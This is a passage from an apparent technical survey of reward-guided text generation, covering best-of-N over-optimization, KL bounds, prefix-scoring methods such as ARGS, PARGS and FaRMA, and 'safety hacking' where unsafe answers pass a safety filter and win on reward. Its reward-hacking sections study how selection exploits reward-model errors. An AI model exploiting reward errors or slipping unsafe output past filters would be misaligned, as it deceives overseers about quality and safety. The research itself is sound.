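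A toy example from Khalaf and colleagues shows how sharply quality can fall as N grows. An answer's quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, where $u$ is the fraction of the base model's possible answers that it outscores on reward. Quality rises with reward up to $u = 0.92$, then falls to zero at the top. If the best possible quality is 1, their formula gives an average quality of 0.19 for a single draft, 0.68 for N = 12, 0.27 for N = 100 and 0.03 for N = 1,000, while the average reward rank keeps rising. Best-of-1,000 is worse than a single draft even though the reward model orders answers correctly across the bottom 92% of the range.

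### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

The same ranking leads to the formula that Mudgal and colleagues use to bound the KL divergence of best-of-N. The rank of a single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest of N ranks has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the chosen answer. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, this comes to

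$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The value is 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. It depends only on N, so one can calculate it without knowing the prompt or the reward model.

The formula is exact if the scores are continuous and no two drafts can tie. When the base model can write the same answer twice, the formula is only an upper bound, because merging several outcomes into one cannot increase a KL divergence. For example, if only two answers are possible and they are equally likely, best-of-10 almost always returns the better one, and the true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, about half the formula's value. The bound is usually close for long answers, which rarely repeat, and can be loose for short ones.

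Best-of-N can also increase an answer's probability at most N-fold, because an answer can win only if it is among the N drafts. If the base model writes a text once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a thousand, no matter how high its reward. Reweighting by $e^{w\,r}$ has no comparable limit that holds for every reward model and weight.

### The measured rise and fall

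Researchers had often seen quality fall under heavy optimization, but measuring the decline takes a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a second reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. In the main experiments, a GPT-3-style base model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers. They selected answers with the proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

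The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the base model's average gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning. In both curves, the coefficient α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

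The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at N = 32 (2.5 nats), the whole gain would be gone by N = 60,000, so the fall is slow when measured in drafts. For reinforcement learning, by the same calculation, the curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies did better. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Switching to a base model with 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization but left the gap between proxy and gold scores almost the same.

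Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both when quality improved and when it declined. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. This matters for comparing token-level guidance with choosing among finished outputs.

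The experiment also misses some reward exploitation because the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Two reward models with similar architectures may share mistakes, and the gold score can't reveal those.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192 for each M.

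That peak grew with quickly diminishing returns, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, although a plain $\log M$ did almost as well.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the improvement from a simplified model. Quality varies between answers with standard deviation σ, K is the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a given prompt:

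$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the base model can't raise the limit. That term is logarithmic in the amount of relevant data, $pM$, so doubling the useful K requires roughly squaring $pM$.

Replacing best-of-N with exponential reweighting of the 8,192 finished answers gave nearly the same fit. With a pool this large, the reweighting approximates the target distribution of guided decoding. A token-level decoder with perfect prefix scores would therefore still be limited by its reward model.

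### Does quality always rise and then fall?

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that reward exploitation is inevitable. Their theorem covers methods that shift probability steadily toward higher reward ranks as some setting increases, such as N in best-of-N. Under these methods, average quality has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Exploitation is the rise followed by a fall, so even where the theorem applies, a decline isn't inevitable.

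The theorem is also too broad as stated. It requires quality to be bounded but places no other real restriction on how quality varies with reward rank. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 0.6 and 0.8 and again in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality then rises from 0.20 for one draft to 0.30 at N = 3, falls to 0.03 at N = 25, and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds when quality has a single peak or a single dip as a function of rank, as in the toy example above.

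In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with trained reward models, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each prompt, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. The proxy reward models were much smaller, at 44 million parameters, and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. As N increased, quality rose and then fell in some runs and fell from the start in others. In a few, it recovered at large N. Exploitation was more pronounced when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels.

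If there is a single peak, one can look for it and stop there. This is the idea behind their algorithm, HedgeTune. An operator first collects a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and trusted quality scores, perhaps from a larger model that is too expensive to use all the time. HedgeTune converts the rewards to ranks and finds the N at which the slope of average quality is zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

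Here $q(u)$ is the quality at rank $u$. In the toy example, the solution is N = 12.49, which rounds to 12.

HedgeTune can also tune *soft* best-of-N, which picks one of the N drafts at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. Lowering λ makes the choice depend less on the reward, much as lowering the reward weight does in guided decoding. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, with N up to 1,000. They reversed the relationship between reward and quality for the top-scoring summaries. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50. HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs calibration data. Without trusted quality scores, an operator can't locate the peak this way, and a peak found on one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

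### Penalizing what the reward model doesn't know

Another approach is *pessimism*, which means doubting a high reward when there is little reason to trust it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply this to the whole output distribution in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. According to Khalaf and colleagues, that paper proves that best-of-N suffers from reward exploitation when N is large. Its remedy replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which is heavier for large increases in an answer's probability.

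Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, derive the solution for a closely related method. Each answer's base probability gets multiplied by

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-c}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the cutoff $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows in a straight line with the reward. If one answer scores 1 above the cutoff and another 10 above it, the second gains a factor of 10 over the first. Under exponential reweighting at w = 1, it would gain a factor of about 8,100. A single wildly overrated answer therefore does much less damage.

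However, the penalty applies equally to answers that deserve their high rewards. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, say that Huang and colleagues' method stops quality from falling as N grows, but for most models it struggles to beat best-of-N at a well-chosen N. Block is also an author of Huang and colleagues' paper.

Yu and colleagues instead penalize individual answers that appear atypical, a method they call *caution*. They train a small network on typical answers from the base model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. When the prediction error is large, the answer is probably unlike those in the training data. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest adjusted reward.

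They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and N from 1 to 512. They measured true quality by whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, so they needed no gold reward model. They trained the prediction network only on answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table gives percent accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

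| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The most severe collapse in this section is on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult and mostly non-mathematical tasks, where the reward model selected wrong answers almost every time at N = 512. On both of the harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward entirely worked better than combining it with caution. Caution can reduce the effect of a bad reward model, but it doesn't correct the model's errors.

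The reward model favoured one wrong answer that worked through a problem in numbered steps. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond's laundry and David's is 100 pounds, but the answer halves David's load instead of Sarah's and arrives at 50. The reward model placed this answer at the 99.8th percentile of all scored answers. With the caution penalty, it fell to 996th out of 1,000.

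The final number in the answer was also not in the required format. Caution favours answers in a familiar format, so some of its improvement may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

### When a safety filter comes first

Many systems use two learned models to choose an answer. A safety model removes drafts that it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring draft from the rest. Wachi and colleagues call this constrained best-of-N. They use *safety hacking* to mean choosing an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

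The safety score only has to clear a threshold, and the system then picks the draft with the highest reward among those that pass. Suppose that 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the filter, and have higher rewards than any safe draft could get. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 drafts, and 99% of the time with 500. A filter that makes very few mistakes on average can therefore still fail badly if the reward model gives high rewards to the unsafe drafts it misses.

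The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, ranked them. A separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark determined which answers were actually unsafe. Among cases where at least one answer passed the filter, the share in which the chosen answer was unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256.

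This share seems to have risen mainly because the reward model, Beaver, scored some unsafe answers above safe ones, not because more drafts gave unsafe answers more chances to pass the filter. At N = 256, every draft that passed was unsafe in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the drafts and the filter the same, the unsafe share fell as N grew, to 6.8%.

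They also tried a pessimistic version that used the chi-squared penalty. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to the rate for choosing at random among the drafts that passed. With Skywork, its unsafe share was higher than ordinary selection's (8.7% against 6.8%), because the penalty also limited the influence of a reward model that favored safe answers. These percentages are estimates, since the HarmBench classifier makes mistakes. The underlying theory assumes N independent, complete drafts, so it doesn't cover methods that use scores while the text is still being written.

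## What can a score for an unfinished text mean?

Best-of-N runs the reward model only on finished texts, the kind of text it was trained on. A token-level decoder needs a score for every prefix, and researchers disagree about what that score should measure. The choice affects how good the guided text can be and determines which scoring mistakes the decoder can exploit.

### Training on finished texts leaves prefix scores open

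ARGS takes the simplest approach and scores the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the reward model's training does not justify this. According to their Theorem 1, a reward model trained on finished texts with the Bradley-Terry loss may give an unfinished text any value.

The proof writes the score of a text as a sum of contributions, one per token:

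$$r(x, y_{1:i}) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} r_j$$

Preference data constrain only the total for a finished text. Suppose a three-token answer has a reward of 3. Token contributions of (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 3) and (50, −90, 43) all sum to 3, so they give the same loss, but the scores after two tokens are 2, 0 and −40, respectively.

Rashid and colleagues use the example of a (0, 0, 3) pattern, in which every unfinished prefix scores zero and the last token receives the whole reward. A reward model that scores this way could rank finished answers perfectly. In guided decoding, though, it would add zero to every candidate before the last token, so up to that point the decoder would write exactly what the base model would have written.

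When answers vary in length, adding a constant to the reward of every finished answer can change the length of the guided text under this model. The same constant changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the choice that best-of-N makes. The end marker can be a candidate at many steps, and it is the only candidate that produces a finished text with a nonzero score. In this decoder, adding 5 to that score would therefore multiply the odds of stopping by $e^5$, or about 148, at w = 1. Subtracting 5 would divide the odds by 148, and the answers would run longer.

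The theorem is only about what the loss permits. A trained network uses the same weights for prefixes and finished texts, and a text that lacks only its final full stop looks much like a finished one, so its prefix scores are unlikely to be arbitrary. ARGS is evidence of this, since it raised the reward of finished responses by almost 20% over greedy decoding, which it would not have done with meaningless prefix scores.

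Rashid and colleagues also tested a real reward model on unfinished texts. They sampled 40 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. With ties left out, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut ones, which is no better than guessing.

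This is suggestive, but there were only about ten pairs at each length. Random guessing would match people's choices on at least eight pairs out of ten about 5% of the time. People may also be poor judges of which half-written summary will turn out better. A stronger test would be to finish each summary many times and check whether the prefix scores predicted the results.

### Letting prefixes inherit the label

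The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on prefixes directly. Their method is PARGS, short for Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling. It cuts both answers in a preference pair after i tokens and keeps the annotator's label:

$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{c,1:i}) - r(x,y_{r,1:i})\big)$$

There is one such loss for every length i. To save computation, Rashid and colleagues trained on a random subset of the prefix pairs, 1.5 to 2 times as large as the set of full pairs. PARGS decodes like ARGS, except that it samples from the adjusted probabilities, while ARGS usually picks the top token.

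No annotator ever compared the prefixes. A losing answer may start well and go wrong in its last sentence, but its opening still gets the losing label. As with FUDGE's labels, the hope is that such errors average out. Lemma 2 describes what the scores mean if they do. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, any two prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(s_1) - r(s_2)\big) = P\big(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid y_1 \text{ begins with } s_1,\ y_2 \text{ begins with } s_2\big)$$

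The difference between two scores is thus the log odds that an answer with one opening beats an answer with the other. If answers that begin with $s_1$ win 80% of these comparisons, the difference is 1.39, and at w = 1 the decoder multiplies the odds of $s_1$ by four. As with RAD, these scores reflect the continuations in the dataset, not the base model's.

Besides a flexible network, Lemma 2 assumes that one score per opening can reproduce all the annotators' preferences, which isn't always possible. Suppose opening A always leads to a reward of 0, B leads to 3 or −3 with equal chance, and C always leads to 3. If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, A beats B half the time, so A and B need equal scores. C beats A 95% of the time, which requires a gap of 3, but it beats B only 75% of the time, which requires a gap of 1.1. No three scores meet all these conditions, so training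 can only fit them approximately.

The training data also contain few comparisons like the ones the decoder makes. At each step, the decoder compares prefixes that differ only in their last token, but two answers to the same prompt usually diverge within the first few words. The network therefore has to generalize from comparisons between much less similar texts.

*Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers this work, tests the inherited labels. Rashid cut losing summaries at 25% or 50% of their length, had the base model write three completions of each, and used a reward model to compare them with the winning summary. The winning summary won 62% of the time with the 25% cut and 60% with the 50% cut. The thesis does not make clear whether a win means beating all three completions, where chance would give 25%, or beating them on average, where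 chance would give 50%. The test also does not compare two openings, so the winning summary could be ahead only because the base model writes worse summaries than the people or models that wrote the dataset's summaries.

PARGS generally did better than ARGS in its developers' tests, but it doesn't sample from the usual target distribution. Theorem 3 in the PARGS paper explains why. For each length i, define a distribution over prefixes of that length:

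$$q_i(s) \propto p(s \mid x)\, e^{w\,r(s)}$$

This would be the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence if every text had to stop after i tokens. For a prefix $s$ of i − 1 tokens, PARGS chooses the next token $v$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{q_i(sv)}{q_{i-1}(s)}$$

The numerator and denominator of this ratio come from two different distributions, whereas those of an ordinary next-token probability come from the same one. Suppose the base model writes openings A and B from the example above equally often, and one more token settles the reward after B. PARGS gives A and B the same score because each beats the other half the time, so $q_1$ gives them equal probability. At w = 1, however, $q_2$ puts 91% of its probability on texts that begin with B, because it weights the reward of 3 so heavily. PARGS chooses the first token according to $q_1$, even though it uses the scores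 of $q_2$ one token later.

Rashid and colleagues regard this mismatch as a necessary trade-off, since the exact next-token probabilities require a sum over exponentially many continuations. The sum is indeed out of reach, but the mismatch comes from the choice of score. The distributions for neighbouring lengths agree, up to a constant for each length, when

$$e^{w\,r(s)} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{w\,r(sv)}\big]$$

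Rohatgi and colleagues give the same recursion for the exact prefix score. If a scorer satisfied it, its scores for prefixes of different lengths would not conflict, but PARGS's loss does nothing to enforce it.

### Scoring a prefix by its best continuation

A year later, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticized PARGS for a different reason. Its counterexample has four answers to one prompt. The best answer and two bad ones share an opening, S, while a middling answer has a different opening, T. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best answer beat the middling one, and the middling one beat each of the bad ones.

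S therefore won one of its three comparisons with T. By Lemma 2, the preference probability for S is 1/3, and its score is 0.69 lower than T's. At w = 1, this halves the odds of S, although only S can lead to the best answer.

The criticism is partly sound, because the scores do depend on which pairs the annotators happened to see. If they had compared the best answer with the middling one three times instead of once, S would have won three of five comparisons and received the higher score, even though the answers would have been the same. But it isn't obvious that a decoder should choose S. If the base model tends to write the bad answers after S, avoiding S might be sensible.

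Controlled Decoding scores a prefix by the average reward of the answers the base model would write after it. In a counterexample to this method, the base model follows prefix S with an answer that has a reward of 6 or one that has a reward of −6, with equal chance. It always follows prefix T with an answer that has a reward of 4. The averages are 0 for S and 4 for T, so Controlled Decoding favours T, even though S can lead to the higher reward. Rashid and colleagues blame the score's dependence on the base model. They argue that guidance is supposed to improve on what the base model writes, so the value of a prefix should depend only on the rewards of finished texts.

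They propose to score each prefix by the best finished text that begins with it:

$$V_{\max}(s) = \max_{y \text{ beginning with } s} r(x,y)$$

In the example, S would get 6 and T would get 4. Nobody can search every continuation, but the score has a local property that a network can learn:

$$V_{\max}(s) = \max_v V_{\max}(sv)$$

If a scorer satisfies this condition at every prefix and gives every finished text its reward, then its score for each prefix must equal the reward of that prefix's best continuation. Rashid's thesis proves this by working backwards from the last token.

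The resulting method is called FaRMA, for Faster Reward Model for Alignment. Its training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers and a loss that penalizes the squared difference between a prefix's score and the highest score among its one-token extensions. The second loss resembles CD-Q's, but uses a maximum where CD-Q uses an average. The network outputs scores for all possible next tokens in one pass, so taking the maximum requires no extra calls. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a prefix that can lead to the best text never scores lower than any other prefix, which neither PARGS nor Controlled Decoding can guarantee.

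On TL;DR, FaRMA was much faster than earlier token-level methods, taking 2.99 seconds per response compared with 19.4. It made about 53 reward-model calls per response, while ARGS made about 597. Some of the speed difference probably comes from how the methods were implemented, because ARGS was barely slower than GenARM in the GenARM paper's timings. Rashid and colleagues also ran Controlled Decoding with ten calls per token, although its original scorer needs only one.

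There is less clear evidence that FaRMA's score is better. On TL;DR, FaRMA averaged 2.05 under a separate whole-output reward model, against 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of more varied instructions, Rashid reports a slightly higher reward for PARGS (−1.01) than for FaRMA (−1.20), but the gap is smaller than either standard error. Errors that the two reward models share would not show up in these averages.

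The GSM8K word problems provide a more independent test because each answer is either right or wrong. According to the thesis, FaRMA raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 43% to 69%. The thesis gives no PARGS or Controlled Decoding results on that benchmark, so the gain may not come from the best-continuation score.

### Which score is right depends on the aim and the weight

The second counterexample shows what assumption about the rest of the text each score depends on. Suppose the base model writes S and T equally often, and the next token after S determines whether the reward is 6 or −6.

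If the base model wrote everything after the current token, S's average reward would be 0, and the plain average would correctly rank T higher. But the decoder also guides the next token. At w = 1, it multiplies the odds of the good ending by $e^{12}$, so S's average reward is almost exactly 6. At w = 0.1, the good ending is only 3.3 times as likely as the bad one, and S's average reward is 3.2, less than T's certain 4.

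Sampling from the reweighted distribution requires the exact prefix score, which is an exponential average:

$$V_w(s) = \frac{1}{w}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

For S, this is about 5.3 at w = 1 and about 1.7 at w = 0.1. T scores 4 at both weights. The exact target therefore ranks S above T at w = 1 and below it at w = 0.1, and they are equal at w ≈ 0.34.

Rohatgi and colleagues also write this score as a maximization. It equals the expected reward of the best guided continuation minus a penalty, which is that continuation's KL divergence from the base model divided by w. At w = 1, the continuation of S has an expected reward of 6.0 and a divergence of 0.69 nats, so the score is 5.3. At w = 0.1, the expected reward is 3.2 and the divergence is 0.15 nats. The penalty is then 1.5, so the score is 1.7. The exact score therefore includes a penalty for diverging from the base model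 in the rest of the text.

This score lies between the plain average and the best case. As w approaches zero, the penalty for departing from the base model becomes too large to justify any departure, and $V_w$ approaches the plain average. As w grows, the penalty becomes negligible. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* states that the score then converges to the value of the best possible continuation.

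The table gives the probability that the decoder chooses S under each score.

| Score | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40% | 2% | Below 0.001% |
| Exponential average (exact target) | 44% | 79% | 99.5% |
| Best continuation | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |

At w = 0.1, the plain average is closer to the exact target than the best-continuation score is, and it falls on the same side of 50% as the target. At w = 1, the plain average is badly wrong and the best-continuation score is much closer. Which score is closer depends on the weight multiplied by the spread of the rewards, so the same weight can be high for one reward model and low for another. For example, w = 0.1 with rewards of 6 and −6 is equivalent to w = 1 with rewards of 0.6 and −0.6.

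*Q♯* (2025) gives a similar counterexample to Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling. One branch always earns 0.1. Under the base model, the other earns 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise, for a plain average of 0.05. As w grows without limit, Controlled Decoding always takes the first branch and earns 0.1, while the exact policy takes the second and earns 1. By the formula above, however, the second branch has the higher exact score only when w exceeds about 1.4, so at lower weights Controlled Decoding correctly scores the first branch higher.

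Rashid and colleagues' objection to Controlled Decoding is therefore correct if the aim is to reach the best possible text, no matter how far it is from the base model. But sampling from the reweighted distribution requires a score that depends on the base model, because the distribution itself does. The 2025 paper says that relying on the base model for the value function "does not make sense", though in his thesis Rashid says only that it "can introduce a bias".

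FaRMA doesn't fully pursue the first aim either. Its decoder adds the score to the base model's log probability for the next token, which penalizes a candidate if that token is unlikely but doesn't account for unlikely tokens further ahead until the decoder reaches them.

### What each score lets the decoder exploit

Four invented prefixes show how the scores differ when good outcomes are rare. Suppose that the reward of 20 in the third is an error in the reward model's scoring and that the text is really worth 0.

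| What the base model writes next | Plain average | Exponential, w = 0.1 | Exponential, w = 1 | Exponential, w = 3 | Best continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a reward of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 or −6 with equal chance | 0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 20 once in 1,000 texts, otherwise 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 13.1 | 17.7 | 20 |
| 6 once in a million texts, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 6 |

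The mistaken 20 barely changes the plain average. Because the average gives little weight to any rare outcome, it protects against rare errors in the reward model but also misses some rare texts that deserve high scores. It does not protect against common errors, such as overrated long answers, because these raise the average of every prefix that usually leads to them.

With the exponential average at w = 1, the mistaken text raises its prefix's score to 13.1, far above the score of the prefix that always earns 4. The error comes from the reward model, which gives the whole output a reward of 20, and the prefix score reflects that reward correctly. The exponential average is also hard to estimate. In 1,000 sampled continuations, the mistaken text has a 37% chance of never appearing, which would make the estimate 0. If it appears once, the estimate is 13.1.

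The best-continuation score also overrates prefixes whose high-reward continuations the base model will almost never write. The prefix in the last row, for example, has a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 6. At w = 1, its exact score is practically zero, but its best-continuation score is 6, which is higher than the safe prefix's 4. The consequence depends on where the unlikely part is.

Suppose the high-scoring ending is a single token with a base probability of one in a million. A score advantage of 6 multiplies its odds by 403, so the decoder still writes it only about once in 2,500 attempts. Nearly every time, the decoder gives up a guaranteed 4 and gets 0. This is a prefix-score error, because the prefix's high score reflected an ending that almost never comes.

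If the same improbability is spread over six tokens, each with a base probability of 0.1, a decoder with exact best-continuation scores chooses the right token about 98% of the time at each step and reaches the reward of 6 in 88% of attempts. The optimistic scores lead to a high reward here, but also to a KL divergence of about 12 nats, twice that of best-of-1,000. The text may be so unusual that the reward model's score for it means little.

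The shortcut that produced "hamburgars" in the experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues is a real example of this optimism. It gives every prefix without an "e" the same score. For a reward that only checks for the letter, this is exactly the best-continuation score, because any such prefix can be finished without an "e".

The same example shows that best-continuation scores have a weakness even when they are exact. A writer can recover from almost any bad opening, if only by apologizing and starting again, so the best text with a bad opening may be almost as good as the best text overall. In that case, the scores would be nearly equal for most candidates and would give the decoder little guidance until late in the text.

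A learned scorer makes errors, and taking the maximum of its scores favors tokens it has scored too high. If 150,000 candidate tokens have equal true scores, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.45 too high on average. FaRMA's training uses this highest estimate as the target for the preceding prefix. Averaging over the same candidates would largely cancel the errors.

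FaRMA's training data may make this worse. The loss that compares a prefix with its extensions uses prefixes from winning answers, but it takes the maximum over the whole vocabulary. Most of those extensions never occur in any training answer, so neither loss directly determines their scores, and the problem in Theorem 1 recurs for them. FaRMA's decoding also adds the prefix score before it shortlists the top k tokens, whereas ARGS and PARGS shortlist by base probability alone. An overrated token can therefore enter FaRMA's shortlist even if the base model ranks it very low.

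PARGS avoids the maximum, but it can still give a prefix a high score for a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, the careful writers in a preference dataset might often begin with "According to", and their answers might win 80% of the time because the facts that follow are correct. The opening would then get a high score, but a base model that doesn't know the facts could also write it and then invent a source. The score would be wrong for the model that the decoder is guiding, even though it was accurate for the people who wrote the dataset.

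## What goes wrong as the reward is given more weight, and what holds it back?

A low reward weight can leave the base model's biases in place even when the reward is correct. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning text 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user prefers the neutral text, which has a reward of 2, while the left-leaning text has a reward of 1. The exact target gives the neutral text a probability of only 23% at w = 1, compared with 69% at w = 3.

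Operators therefore have a good reason to raise the weight, but doing so also magnifies every mistake in the scores. Wang and colleagues distinguish two resulting failures. In *over-steering*, the decoder moves so far from the base model that the text degenerates and its reward falls. In *reward hacking*, which they define more narrowly than most papers do, the reward keeps rising while a separate judge rates the text lower. Over-steering therefore suggests errors in the prefix scores, while reward hacking suggests an error in the reward model.

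### How the scores change with the weight

Both problems appeared in earlier work. Wang and colleagues report that Khanov and colleagues had documented over-steering in ARGS when the reward weight was large. Deng and Raffel found a milder trade-off with RAD, where a larger weight made the text less toxic but also less fluent.

The length of the shortlist still has little effect on the reward with a newer base model. When Wang and colleagues doubled it from 10 to 20, ARGS's average reward went from 3.23 to 3.20, while the time per response rose from 30 to 55 seconds.

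Wang and colleagues tested for reward hacking by running ARGS with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, at reward weights (w) of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They used GPT-4 to compare 300 of the responses with the base model's unguided responses. They found no sign of hacking at w = 0.5. At larger weights the average reward rose, but ARGS won or tied less than 40% of the comparisons, so GPT-4 preferred the unguided response more than 60% of the time.

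The default weight in the original ARGS paper was 1.5, which is within the range where Wang and colleagues found problems. However, the two papers used different reward models, and the effect of a weight depends on the spread of the scores it multiplies. Wang and colleagues' version of ARGS also adds an end marter after each candidate token before scoring it, so the reward model scores text that is marked as finished but stops mid-sentence. They report that rewards usually vary more across such fragments than across complete answers, which may be why ARGS worked best at a weight of 0.5 in their tests and Controlled Decoding at 1.5.

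*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for ARGS. With Qwen3-1.7B as the base model, ARGS lowered the average reward from 1.81 to −9.57 on 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval, but raised it from −6.47 to −3.51 on 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. These scores came from a larger reward model in the same family as the guiding one. We can't tell whether the AlpacaEval result was over-steering or hacking without the guiding model's own scores for the finished texts.

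ARGS can also improve results on measures that don't use a reward model. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, which used weights of 0.5 and 1.0, ARGS raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 84% to 92%. On HH-RLHF prompts, the score from a Gemini judge rose only slightly, from 8.03 to 8.12. A moderate weight can bring real gains, but it has to be tuned for each reward model and task.

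### What the text looks like

Responses can become more repetitive even as their average reward rises. Wang and colleagues tried a version of Controlled Decoding that stretched each prompt's rewards so that the worst of ten sampled answers got 0 and the best got a fixed maximum of up to 15. On questions from Reddit, this lowered a diversity score based on repeated phrases from 0.79 to 0.69, and a measure of how closely the response matched the prompt from 0.64 to 0.61. The average reward still rose from 2.95 to 3.09.

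One of the answers that Wang and colleagues present as a success contains stock phrases. When asked about overdosing on medication, the guided model sensibly refuses and refers the user to emergency services. It then writes that it can't provide further assistance, but the next two sentences both begin "I can also help you". A reward model that scores offers of help highly could produce this pattern, but a single example can't establish the cause.

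Some base models repeat themselves even without guidance. In unguided answers to AlpacaEval, Hu and colleagues found that about 19% of Llama-3.2-1B's three-word sequences were repeats, compared with 3.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's. When asked how to wrap a present neatly, the Llama model began by repeating the question. Repetition in guided text is therefore evidence against guidance only if the same model's unguided text repeats less.

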